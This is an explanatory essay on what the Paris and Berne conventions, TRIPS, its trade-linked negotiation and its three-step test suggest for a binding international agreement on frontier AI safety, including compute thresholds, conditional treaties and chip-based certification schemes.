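# What intellectual property treaties suggest for binding international agreements on frontier AI safety

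## Intellectual property treaties and the search for a frontier AI agreement

Intellectual property treaties are agreements in which states promise to protect the inventions, writings and brands of one another's citizens. The most far-reaching is the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments signed in 1994 as part of the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). It binds all 166 current WTO members. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, although a growing number of governments, scientists and company heads want an international agreement on their safety. TRIPS is one of the few agreements in which nearly all trading states accepted detailed duties in a field that private companies dominate and could bring formal complaints against states that fell short.

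### Rights that stop at the border

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed number of years, in return for publishing how it works. Copyright gives an author control over the copying of a book, a song or a computer program. It covers the particular text but not its ideas, so anyone may write another novel about a shipwreck. Both rights are territorial, so a French patent has force only in France, and a Brazilian factory may copy the invention unless the inventor also holds a patent in Brazil.

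This made it hard for nineteenth-century inventors to protect their work abroad. Patent offices rewarded only new inventions, and publication in one country could destroy an invention's novelty everywhere else, so inventors had to apply in every country at roughly the same time, under conflicting laws. According to the *RAI Explainer*, a short history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), American inventors and manufacturers threatened to boycott the Vienna Exposition of 1873 unless Austria protected foreigners better. Austria offered temporary protection for the exhibition. Ten years later, eleven countries signed the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property.

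The Paris Convention rests on two rules. Under national treatment, a country must give foreigners the same protection as its own citizens. Under the right of priority, an applicant who files in one member state has twelve months for patents, or six for trademarks and designs, to file in the others and keep the original date. Neither rule fixes how strong the protection has to be. Switzerland and Italy, both founding members, granted no patents on medicines as such until the late 1970s. This was consistent with the convention because they refused domestic and foreign drug companies alike.

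The Berne Convention of 1886, which grew out of a campaign by Victor Hugo and a society of authors, went further for copyright. Protection is automatic, with no registration, and in the modern text it lasts at least fifty years after the author's death. Berne had minimum standards long before TRIPS. Any member can veto a substantive change, and members have not substantially revised the convention since 1971.

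Both conventions had weak provisions for dealing with states that broke their commitments, and little on courts, damages or seizures. A state could in principle take another to the International Court of Justice over the meaning of either text, but members could opt out of that clause, and governments almost never brought such cases. The secretariat that administered the conventions from 1893 had a staff of seven. Its successor, the World Intellectual Property Organization, runs filing systems, trains patent offices and offers arbitration, but it cannot penalise a state.

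### What TRIPS added

TRIPS incorporates the substantive rules of Paris and most of those of Berne by reference and adds to them. The first of its seven parts sets general principles, including national treatment and a "most favoured nation" rule, under which any advantage a member gives to the citizens of one country must go to the citizens of all members. The longest part sets minimum standards for copyright, trademarks, geographical names such as Champagne, industrial designs, patents, chip layouts and trade secrets. Members must grant patents in all fields of technology, including medicines, for at least twenty years from filing, and must protect computer programs as literary works. They may exceed the minimum standards but can fall below them only through exceptions, most of which must pass a broadly worded three-step test.

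A separate part of TRIPS deals with domestic enforcement, which the older conventions barely addressed. A member's courts must have the power to order an infringer to stop and to pay damages. Its customs officers must be able to hold suspected counterfeits at the border, and wilful counterfeiting or piracy on a commercial scale must be a crime. TRIPS lets each country choose its legal method and does not require special courts. The remaining parts cover the procedures for obtaining rights, the settlement of disputes, transition periods for poorer members, and a council that reviews how members apply the agreement.

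The change in dispute settlement mattered most. A state that believes another has broken TRIPS can take it to the WTO, where a panel, usually of three experts, decides the case. If the losing state does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate through trade. Members filed 25 TRIPS complaints in the first ten years, whereas the equivalent clauses of the older conventions had gone unused for decades. However, the WTO's appeals tribunal has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Many poorer states accepted TRIPS reluctantly, in exchange for better access to rich markets, and CSIS records the long-running criticism that it moves wealth from countries that import technology to countries that export it.

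### Frontier AI commitments in December 2026

The promises that now cover frontier AI are mostly voluntary, and several come from the companies that build the models. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump published it the same day under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies undertook to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intend. They also accepted outside audits and a board-level committee to review reports on their internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. "Morally binding" was Trump's description.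 Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, which suggests that foreign inspectors would have difficulty too. The accord is between one government and its own industry, and it gives no other state any rights.

On 21 September, leaders or ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. They asked UN members to "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Two days later, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance,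 global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for states to evaluate frontier models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is the most detailed text signed jointly by governments and companies. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the day, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A day later, the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. The wording is weaker where another state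 might want to check compliance. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" in reporting incidents.

The published texts of the Paris Call differ on verification. In the French president's office's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The same sentence in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not include verification. This makes no legal difference in a declaration, but states could litigate over that one word for years if it were in a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed to larger gaps: the signatories agreed no shared limits on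 risk, the United States did not sign although its Treasury Secretary took part, and China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Treaties usually take much longer to negotiate. The talks that produced TRIPS, for example, ran from 1986 to 1994.

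The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. It binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect once five signatories have done so, including three Council members. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (November 2025), Hoxtell judged that the treaty's value would depend on whether countries outside Europe ratified it, and expected it to be weakened by its exemptions for national security uses and most private-sector activity. Private companies build the frontier models, so the treaty leaves most of the frontier AI safety problem unaddressed. China also took no part in the negotiations.

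According to Hoxtell, the negotiators had to choose between precise, demanding duties and a text that many states would sign. Many EU governments preferred wide participation, partly because the EU's AI Act already bound them to stricter rules. The United States pressed for high-level principles and a focus on public uses of AI because Congress had not settled how to regulate companies.

### Compute thresholds and a conditional treaty

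Proposals for a stricter agreement usually start from a compute threshold, a limit or trigger based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. A leading data-centre chip from 2022 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little under twelve days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

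*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects vastly different levels from laws and from proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who set or proposed it | Time for 10,000 such chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge | under 3 hours |
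| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; PauseAI | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 116 days |

Compute is an attractive trigger because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so they can be counted. But it is a crude proxy for capability. The link between the two is an observed regularity, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computation that developers spend on a model after its initial training. Most proposals therefore use the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and they provide for revising it. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet every year to review the number. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds,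 suggest revising it as often as every couple of months, which no body of states could do if each had a veto, as under Berne.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty based on such a threshold. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would set and revise the threshold. Developers of models above it would have to let the institutes examine those models during development, with access to their inner workings as well as their answers. Accredited private auditors would check the developers' security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses, and states would verify compliance by tracking chips and carrying out inspections. The treaty is conditional in that development could continue unless the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable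 risk, in which case the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

The trigger for a pause is harder to define than the threshold. Evaluation of AI models is a young science, and the UK institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe, so deciding that a risk is "unacceptable" is a matter of judgement. The institute best placed to make that judgement may be the one in the developer's own country, since others may lack the security clearance for deep access, so the paper expects institutes to recognise one another's results. TRIPS similarly relies on national authorities to apply common minimum rules. Unlike TRIPS, however, the proposed provisions include no tribunal to hear a complaint that a state approved its own company's model without proper scrutiny, and no penalty if it did.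 The paper also holds that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, but neither country signed the September call or the Paris Call.

### Why look at intellectual property

Writers on AI agreements usually look to arms control for precedents. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, cite the International Atomic Energy Agency and the surprise inspections available under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These comparisons fit the physical side of AI well, because data centres, like enrichment plants, are large and hard to hide. They fit the models less well, because frontier models come mainly from private companies that sell them across borders in ordinary trade, and anyone who obtains a finished model's file can easily copy it. Intellectual property treaties have dealt with private firms and easily copied goods for well over a century. Under TRIPS, governments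 have also spent three decades arguing before panels about what loosely worded duties mean, leaving a record of decided cases to study.

Some statistical evidence also supports looking at trade law. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but that those concerning trade or finance and containing enforcement mechanisms have done better. TRIPS concerns trade and has enforcement mechanisms. The finding is weak evidence about any single treaty, since states may write enforcement clauses mainly where they already intend to comply.

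The comparison has an obvious weakness. The owner of a copied drug loses money, notices and complains to a government, whereas a dangerous model under development in another country may have no victim until it is too late. A years-long patent dispute costs the owner royalties, but a similar delay over a frontier model could do much more harm. The question is therefore which parts of TRIPS would still work if states had to keep frontier AI within agreed limits and their rivals had to be able to check that they did.

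## Why states accepted strict rules: trade access and trade pressure

When trade ministers met at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986 to open new trade talks, many of the states that TRIPS now binds did not want such an agreement. A 1988 study by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) found that 49 of the 98 members of the Paris Convention granted no patents on medicines, and 32 granted none on computer programs (cited in Drahos, 2001, *Negotiating Intellectual Property Rights*). Since 1970, India had allowed patents on methods of making drugs but not on the drugs themselves, and a thriving industry of cheap copies had grown up under that law. Developing countries accounted for only about 6% of the world's research and development, so stronger patents mostly meant higher payments to foreigners. Poor importers of technology have often taken this view, and the United States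 gave foreign authors no copyright protection until 1891.

### Moving the subject to the trade talks

In the 1970s developing countries wanted to loosen the Paris Convention, mainly by making it easier for governments to license a patented invention without its owner's consent. A conference to revise the convention opened in 1980 and never finished. American drug companies, by contrast, complained that WIPO had failed to deliver higher standards. Blocs of developing countries could defeat American proposals at WIPO, so the United States moved the issue to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that the WTO later replaced. Drahos describes GATT as a forum where the United States had more influence than any other state.

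Industry supplied the argument for the move. According to Carlos Correa, who led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators, companies led by Pfizer and IBM told the US government that cheap copies filled foreign markets before the original could arrive, so a missing patent law was a barrier to trade (*History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement*, South Centre, 2025). An American trade official then persuaded the European Communities and Japan. GATT also allowed retaliation, which the older conventions did not. Industry expected developing countries to be more reluctant to break a patent commitment if their farm and commodity exports were at risk (Abbott, *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World*, 2025).

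The declaration that ministers adopted at Punta del Este hid the disagreement. One paragraph referred to new rules "as appropriate" on trade-related intellectual property, and the next to a framework on counterfeit goods. Rich countries read this as a mandate for a full treaty. Developing countries maintained for more than two years that they had agreed to discuss only counterfeits. The vague wording got the talks started, but it did not protect the states that had relied on the narrower reading.

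### Section 301 and the watch lists

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices it considers unreasonable and respond with tariffs. In July 1987 the USTR opened a case against Brazil for refusing to patent medicines, and in October 1988 the United States raised tariffs on Brazilian paper products, some drugs and consumer electronics. Less than two months later, ministers met in Montreal to review the trade talks. Correa, who was there, recalls that developing countries were told they would get no concessions on farm goods or textiles unless they accepted an agreement on intellectual property. In June 1990 Brazil's president promised the law the United States wanted, and the tariffs ended on 2 July. According to Drahos, Indian negotiators in Geneva began to find Brazil less supportive.

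Congress had meanwhile added a procedure called Special 301. By 30 April each year, USTR must identify countries whose protection of intellectual property it judges inadequate. Most go on a Watch List or a Priority Watch List, which carry no automatic penalty. The worst offenders become Priority Foreign Countries, and USTR then has 30 days to decide whether to open a Section 301 investigation. The 1988 law made a country's conduct in multilateral negotiations one of the grounds for the Priority Foreign Country designation, so a government that obstructed the TRIPS negotiations risked US tariffs.

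### The single undertaking

The previous round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, had produced separate codes on matters such as subsidies, and governments signed the ones they liked. Negotiators ran the new round as a "single undertaking", in which a state accepted the whole package or none of it, so no government could get the promised access to textile markets without accepting TRIPS. States could not stay under the old rules for long either, because the old GATT expired at the end of 1995. A state that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to its largest markets.

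Developing countries presented their own draft only in May 1990, but they won some concessions. They removed a duty to set up special courts and kept out an exclusive right over the test data that drug companies submit to regulators. They also proposed what became Article 8, which lets members protect public health and nutrition. Rich countries added a condition that such measures must be consistent with the rest of TRIPS, which removes much of the article's effect. Rich countries also had more expertise. Correa recalls junior diplomats in Geneva negotiating with the director of the US Copyright Office.

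Historians of the treaty disagree about how much of this was coercion. Yu (2020), in *TRIPS and Its Contents*, recalls four competing accounts from his earlier work (bargain, coercion, ignorance and self-interest) and leaves readers to choose among them. The negotiators' memoirs in Watal and Taubman (2015), *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement*, describe alliances between rich and poor countries on subjects such as software and medicines. These memoirs are a useful corrective to a purely coercive account, although negotiators have reasons to play down coercion. The tariffs on Brazil and the 1988 law are hard to reconcile with free exchange. They do more to explain why developing countries agreed to negotiate on patents at all, while the single undertaking explains why nearly all of them signed the result.

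### What developing countries got

Rich countries had long limited textile and clothing imports with quotas, which the WTO package abolished over ten years. Importing countries could choose which products to free first, and they left about half of the trade by volume until the last day, 1 January 2005. Most TRIPS duties had applied to developing countries since 2000, so those countries began meeting their side of the bargain five years before the main quotas ended. *The Millennium Round and Developing Countries*, written as advice for the next round of talks, still listed textiles, clothing and footwear among the markets that developing countries should try to open.

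The farm agreement disappointed as well. *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, published by The Corner House, quotes southern policymakers defending TRIPS as part of a package "in which we got agriculture", but argues that the farm deal gave developing countries nothing like what TRIPS gave the United States and Europe. Yu cites a World Bank estimate that TRIPS cost more than $20 billion in payments to the main technology-producing countries, and another estimate that the obligations developing countries took on cost $60 billion a year. Neither estimate counts gains elsewhere in the package, so they cannot settle whether the whole deal was a bad one.

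The promise to end unilateral threats was kept least well. The WTO did restrain Section 301 somewhat, since a 1999 panel let the law stand only because the United States had undertaken to wait for WTO rulings in disputes the WTO covered. But US law allows USTR to list a country for inadequate intellectual property protection even if it complies fully with TRIPS, and Drahos found that the listing process was larger after 1995 than before, with 59 countries named in 2000.

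US trade pressure over intellectual property continues. In April 2026 USTR (2026) reviewed more than 100 trading partners, put 25 on its two watch lists, including the European Union, and named Vietnam a Priority Foreign Country. An investigation followed, and Vietnam's foreign ministry replied that the country was committed to protecting intellectual property (Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam committed to IP protection amid US Section 301 probe* (2026)). USTR has postponed its decision to early 2027, Newsroom America reports. Vietnam also faces broader trade pressure. In late November its trade ministry said that the United States had proposed extra tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods, which could fall to 20% if the two countries signed a trade agreement, according to VietNamNet's *US proposes additional tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods* (2026).

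### TRIPS-plus and the move to other forums

Lawyers call a trade deal "TRIPS-plus" if it requires more protection than TRIPS does. An early example, the 2000 agreement between the United States and Jordan, allows fewer exclusions from patenting. Such deals multiplied after WTO talks collapsed in Cancún in 2003, when the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, announced that the United States would move ahead with the "can-do" countries. These deals also benefit companies from countries that did not sign them. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS, a patent concession that Jordan makes to American companies generally extends to European and Japanese companies.

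Recent deals have kept the intellectual property obligations but dropped the tribunals that settled disputes over them. The agreement that the United States and Malaysia concluded in October 2025 obliges Malaysia to enforce copyright and trademarks strictly. Abbott notes that it provides no tribunal, that a party that sees a breach may act under its own law, and that either party may leave on 180 days' notice. The small state in such a deal takes on the obligations without the protection against arbitrary penalties that had made TRIPS bearable.

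Weaker states also changed venue. In a 2004 article, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer named this practice "regime shifting", which means moving lawmaking from one international body to another in order to change the rules. The United States had done this by moving from WIPO to GATT. Helfer focused on how developing countries and campaign groups then took their objections to bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. The texts they obtained there could not overrule TRIPS, but governments could cite them in favour of looser readings. An AI treaty would face the same tactic, since the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the Paris Call group already offer rival venues.

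### Chips and markets as the reward for joining

TRIPS spread because the states that wanted the rules controlled something the others needed. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing hardware. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) points out that American firms design most of the leading chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and American companies dominate cloud computing.

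The most developed plan for using such leverage is jurisdictional certification. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To qualify, a state might have to license anyone training a model above a compute threshold and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and show that it enforced those licences. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

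Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It leaves enforcement to national regulators. The US regulator, for example, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country supervises them poorly.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. Under most treaties, a state that punishes a violator loses trade and goodwill, so each state prefers to leave punishment to others. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. The rule would also make the agreement more fragile. If a very large market left, the remaining members would have to cut off trade with it or abandon the rule, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few such departures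 could bring down this stronger version of the agreement.

The order of events also differs from TRIPS. Under TRIPS, a WTO member keeps its market access until another member has brought a case, won it and obtained permission to retaliate. A certified state would have to keep qualifying, and would lose access when its certificate lapsed. This suits a technology whose dangers can grow within months, but it makes the system depend heavily on whoever withdraws certificates. The trade bans would also need to fit the exceptions in WTO law, which generally forbids discrimination between members.

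No state has set up such an organisation, and efforts since 2023 have been more modest. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited private bodies certify AI systems, with easier entry to foreign markets as the reward. This would be simpler to arrange, but certifying products on sale does little about a dangerous model that a company is using internally. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments on cross-border enforcement, including whether they have signed cooperation arrangements with other countries or joined AI investigations since 2024. Kushe and Mugdha report that only 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements contain an explicit AI provision, and most of these provisions are only promises to try. They want future agreements to guarantee fair access to compute and advance notice of chip export controls, which could give states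 a reason to accept AI rules, as textile concessions did in the TRIPS bargain.

Other proposals rely only on access to chips. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would tie access to advanced chips to participation, and it would need the cooperation of only the few states that supply them. The best chips are expensive and hard to stockpile, so a country that lost access would soon be affected. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that export controls already put conditions on access and suggests tying access to safety, with a larger market as the reward for manufacturers.

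### How strong the lever would be

The case for linking intellectual property rules to trade is that it brought far more countries under strict rules than persuasion in WIPO had. In 1988, half the members of the Paris Convention did not grant patents on medicines. WTO membership now requires all but the poorest countries to grant them.

Trade access should keep a state in an agreement as long as V − R > C, where V is the value to that state of access to the members' chips and markets, R is the value of what it could get from suppliers outside the agreement, and C is the cost of complying. In 1994 R was close to zero, since no rival bloc offered comparable markets. For chips, R is likely to rise, because China has been building its own AI chip industry under the pressure of American export controls. If Chinese chips gave a country half the value of the members' chips and markets, V − R would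 be half as large. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines chips built to block training above a compute threshold unless the model passes safety checks, acknowledges that states with their own chip factories could leave by going back to ordinary chips. The change would be gradual, giving other states time to react.

A more serious problem is which states trade pressure can influence. The countries pressing for TRIPS had already adopted most of its rules at home and wanted others to follow. With frontier AI, the states whose conduct matters most are the United States and China, and a threat to withhold American chips would not bind the United States. Certification could bind it only through import restrictions, if Europe and other large markets refused AI products from an uncertified United States. Those markets would lose services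 that their own companies use, and the long record of US action under Section 301 suggests that the United States would respond with tariffs.

States may also resent strict rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts a charge often made against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not, and expects chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the restrictions. The TRIPS record on this is mixed. When the United States abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the remaining members suspended several of the intellectual property clauses it had wanted. Yet opposition to TRIPS itself has faded, and Yu finds that developing countries now use its standards to show that their protection is sufficient.

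States that accepted the rules grudgingly still passed patent laws, but after 2000 rich countries complained steadily about weak enforcement. An AI agreement would depend almost entirely on enforcement, because a licensing law does nothing unless a regulator examines the models, and a government that signed only to get chips has little reason to pay for a good regulator. Trager and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their proposed organisation would monitor companies directly for states that asked it to, and its board would include states without frontier developers, which would give those governments more say over the rules than Correa's colleagues had in Geneva.

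## The three-step test and how it has been applied

Every state that joined TRIPS already allowed some uses of protected work without the owner's permission, such as copying pages for a class, making library copies for readers, or experimenting on patented compounds. A treaty that sets minimum standards has to limit such exceptions, because a state could otherwise grant every right on paper and cancel most of them with exemptions. It also has to allow some, or few states would sign. TRIPS handles most exceptions through the three-step test, a single sentence that other negotiators had written for copyright a generation earlier.

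Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, from standards, which state a criterion to apply case by case. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. The three-step test is a standard, though the states that wrote it first considered a rule.

### Stockholm, 1967

For its first eighty years, the Berne Convention contained no general right to control copying. Its members all protected that right at home, but their exceptions to it differed so much that nobody could find common wording. Before a conference in Stockholm to revise the convention, experts from the Swedish government and the convention's secretariat reviewed the national laws. They found exceptions for private use, school anthologies, quotation, press summaries, court proceedings, copies for blind readers and many other purposes, and no government was likely to give all of these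 up.

A complete list of permitted exceptions in the treaty would have been very hard to draw up, and any list would have tempted countries that allowed only a few exceptions to adopt the rest. Some countries made users pay for certain kinds of copying, and a list of free exceptions might have encouraged them to drop that requirement. The draft sent to Stockholm named private use and judicial and administrative purposes, followed by a general clause. Delegates adopted a British proposal that kept only the general clause.

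The three-step test became Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention. Countries may permit copying "in certain special cases", provided it does not "conflict with a normal exploitation of the work" or "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author". The committee's report used photocopying as an example. Making a very large number of copies conflicts with normal exploitation, so a country may not permit it. A fairly large number for use inside companies may be acceptable if the law makes the companies pay the author fairly. A few copies for private or scientific use may be free. Payment could therefore make a use acceptable if it would otherwise unreasonably harm the author's interests, but not if it conflicted with normal exploitation.

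### How the versions differ

The TRIPS negotiators adopted this clause and adjusted it for each kind of right. EU law also uses it, as do the two treaties that WIPO members concluded in 1996 to update copyright and performers' rights for the internet.

| Clause | What it covers | Exceptions allowed | Effect on normal exploitation | Whose interests count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berne 9(2), 1967 | copying of literary and artistic works | "certain special cases" | no conflict | the author |
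| TRIPS 13, 1994 | all exclusive rights in copyright | "certain special cases" | no conflict | the right holder |
| TRIPS 26.2, 1994 | industrial designs | "limited exceptions" | no unreasonable conflict | the owner and third parties |
| TRIPS 30, 1994 | patents | "limited exceptions" | no unreasonable conflict | the owner and third parties |
| WIPO Copyright Treaty 10, 1996 | copyright, including online distribution | "certain special cases" | no conflict | the author |
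| EU Directive 2001/29, Article 5(5) | the exceptions on an EU list | "certain special cases" | no conflict | the right holder |

The patent and design versions are more lenient than the copyright version in two ways. An exception may conflict with the owner's normal exploitation as long as the conflict is not unreasonable, and whoever applies the test must take account of third parties, such as rival manufacturers and patients. The copyright version in TRIPS protects the "right holder", often a publisher or record company, whereas Berne protects the author. For trademarks, Article 17 of TRIPS omits the condition on normal exploitation and requires only that exceptions take account of the owner and third parties.

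The governments that signed the WIPO Copyright Treaty added an agreed statement that countries may extend their existing exceptions to the digital environment and create new ones. The EU's 2001 copyright directive is stricter, because an exception must be on a closed list of twenty-one and also pass the three-step test. The Stockholm delegates had adopted the test instead of such a list.

### Radios in bars and shops

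International tribunals first applied the test in 2000, 33 years after it was created, when two WTO panels did so within three months of each other. The copyright case, *US – Section 110(5)*, concerned music in bars, restaurants and shops. Berne gives songwriters the right to control whether a broadcast of their work is played in public through a loudspeaker. In most countries, a bar with a radio pays a yearly fee to a collecting society, which passes the money on.

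American law was looser. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that George Aiken, who ran a small chicken restaurant in Pittsburgh, owed songwriters nothing for playing a radio through four ceiling speakers. The following year Congress added a similar "homestyle" exemption to the Copyright Act, which let a business play broadcasts for its customers on a single receiver of a kind commonly found in private homes. In 1998, after years of lobbying by restaurant owners, Congress added a much broader "business" exemption. It covered any bar or restaurant under 3,750 square feet (about 350 square metres) and any shop under 2,000 square feet, whatever equipment they used. Larger premises also qualified if they kept to certain limits, such as a maximum of six loudspeakers. The European Communities complained in 1999, prompted by an Irish collecting society.

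The panel first interpreted "certain special cases" to mean that an exception must have clear limits, although the law need not name every situation it covers. The exception must also be narrow in both the kind of use it allows and the number of people it benefits. The panel rejected Europe's argument that an exception also needs a special public purpose, and it did not require Congress to justify its aim of helping small businesses.

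The panel judged how narrow the exemptions were by counting the premises that could use them, including those that did not play music at the time, because a bar without a radio could buy one. It relied on surveys from 1995 and 1999.

| Type of business | Small enough for the homestyle exemption | Small enough for the business exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 16% | 65–70% |
| Bars | 13.5% | 72–73% |
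| Shops | 18% | 27–45% |

The business exemption covered most bars and restaurants, so the panel found that it was not a special case and failed the first condition. The panel still assessed the other two conditions, which makes its report especially useful.

The panel observed that "normal" exploitation can mean what rights owners usually do or what they ought to be able to do, and it used both senses. Exempted uses conflict with normal exploitation when they compete economically with the ways rights owners normally earn money from the right, and deprive them of significant or tangible income. If every use that could earn money counted as a conflict, no exception could pass. The panel included future income. Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* stresses that uses count if they could plausibly acquire "considerable economic or practical importance" later, a phrase from the preparatory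 work for Stockholm. The United States replied that the collecting societies had never licensed many of the smaller premises, so rights owners were losing little. The panel treated existing licensing practice as relevant but not decisive. It also thought that bars might switch from recorded music, which they still had to pay for, to the radio, which had become free. The panel found that the business exemption failed this condition too.

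On the last condition, the panel held that prejudice is unreasonable if the exception causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income to the owner. The two sides' estimates of the loss differed widely. The United States had the burden of proof because it was relying on the exception, and it could not meet that burden with such a large share of premises exempt.

The homestyle exemption passed the test, but it covered very little. Courts had limited it to small premises with simple equipment, and only 13–18% of businesses were small enough to qualify. More importantly, the 1998 law had moved most songs into the business exemption, and both sides agreed that the homestyle exemption now covered only dramatic musical works, such as operas and musicals. Copyright owners had hardly ever licensed shops to play broadcasts of these works and showed no sign of wanting to, so the exemption deprived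 them of no identifiable income. The panel did not have to decide whether the exemption would have passed when it still covered pop songs.

Neither side appealed. The United States kept the business exemption in force all the same, and paid European musicians compensation for a few years.

### Generic drugs before the patent ends

The patent case, *Canada – Pharmaceutical Patents*, concerned the months around the expiry of a drug patent. Before rivals can sell a generic copy of a drug, they have to produce samples, test them and submit the results to a health regulator. In Canada this took three to six and a half years. If rivals could not begin until the patent expired, the owner would in effect keep its monopoly for several more years.

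Canadian law let rivals make and use a patented drug to obtain regulatory approval before the patent expired. In the last six months of the term, they could also manufacture and store the drug for sale the day after expiry. The European Communities challenged both provisions. Canada accepted that they infringed the patent owner's basic rights and relied on Article 30, so it had to prove that each met all three conditions.

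The panel took "limited exception" to mean one that takes away only a small part of the owner's rights. It measured this by looking at the rights themselves and left the economic effect for later. Canada argued that stockpiling left the owner's right to stop sales untouched throughout the term, but the panel answered that the rights to stop others from making and using the drug were just as much part of the patent. Rivals could produce any quantity during the last six months, so the owner lost those two rights completely for that period. Stockpiling therefore failed the first condition, although six months is only 2.5% of a twenty-year term. The panel did not consider the other two conditions, so it never weighed the benefit to patients of getting cheaper drugs a little sooner.

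The exception for regulatory testing passed all three conditions. It was limited because rivals could make only what the regulator required and could sell none of it. The panel accepted that patent owners normally exploit a patent by shutting out competition that would significantly reduce their returns, including for a short period after expiry while rivals start production. It did not treat as normal the much longer delay that arises only when patent law prevents rivals from doing the tests that drug safety law requires, because that delay was a side effect of the two laws combined.

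The condition on legitimate interests produced the closest argument. Drug companies lose years of their patent term, often around half of it, to their own regulatory approval, and Europe argued that fairness entitled them to a matching delay for their rivals. The panel held that an interest is "legitimate" only if public policy or widely shared norms support it. Some governments had lengthened drug patents to make up for the lost years and others had refused, so the panel would not use the test to settle a question that lawmakers were still debating.

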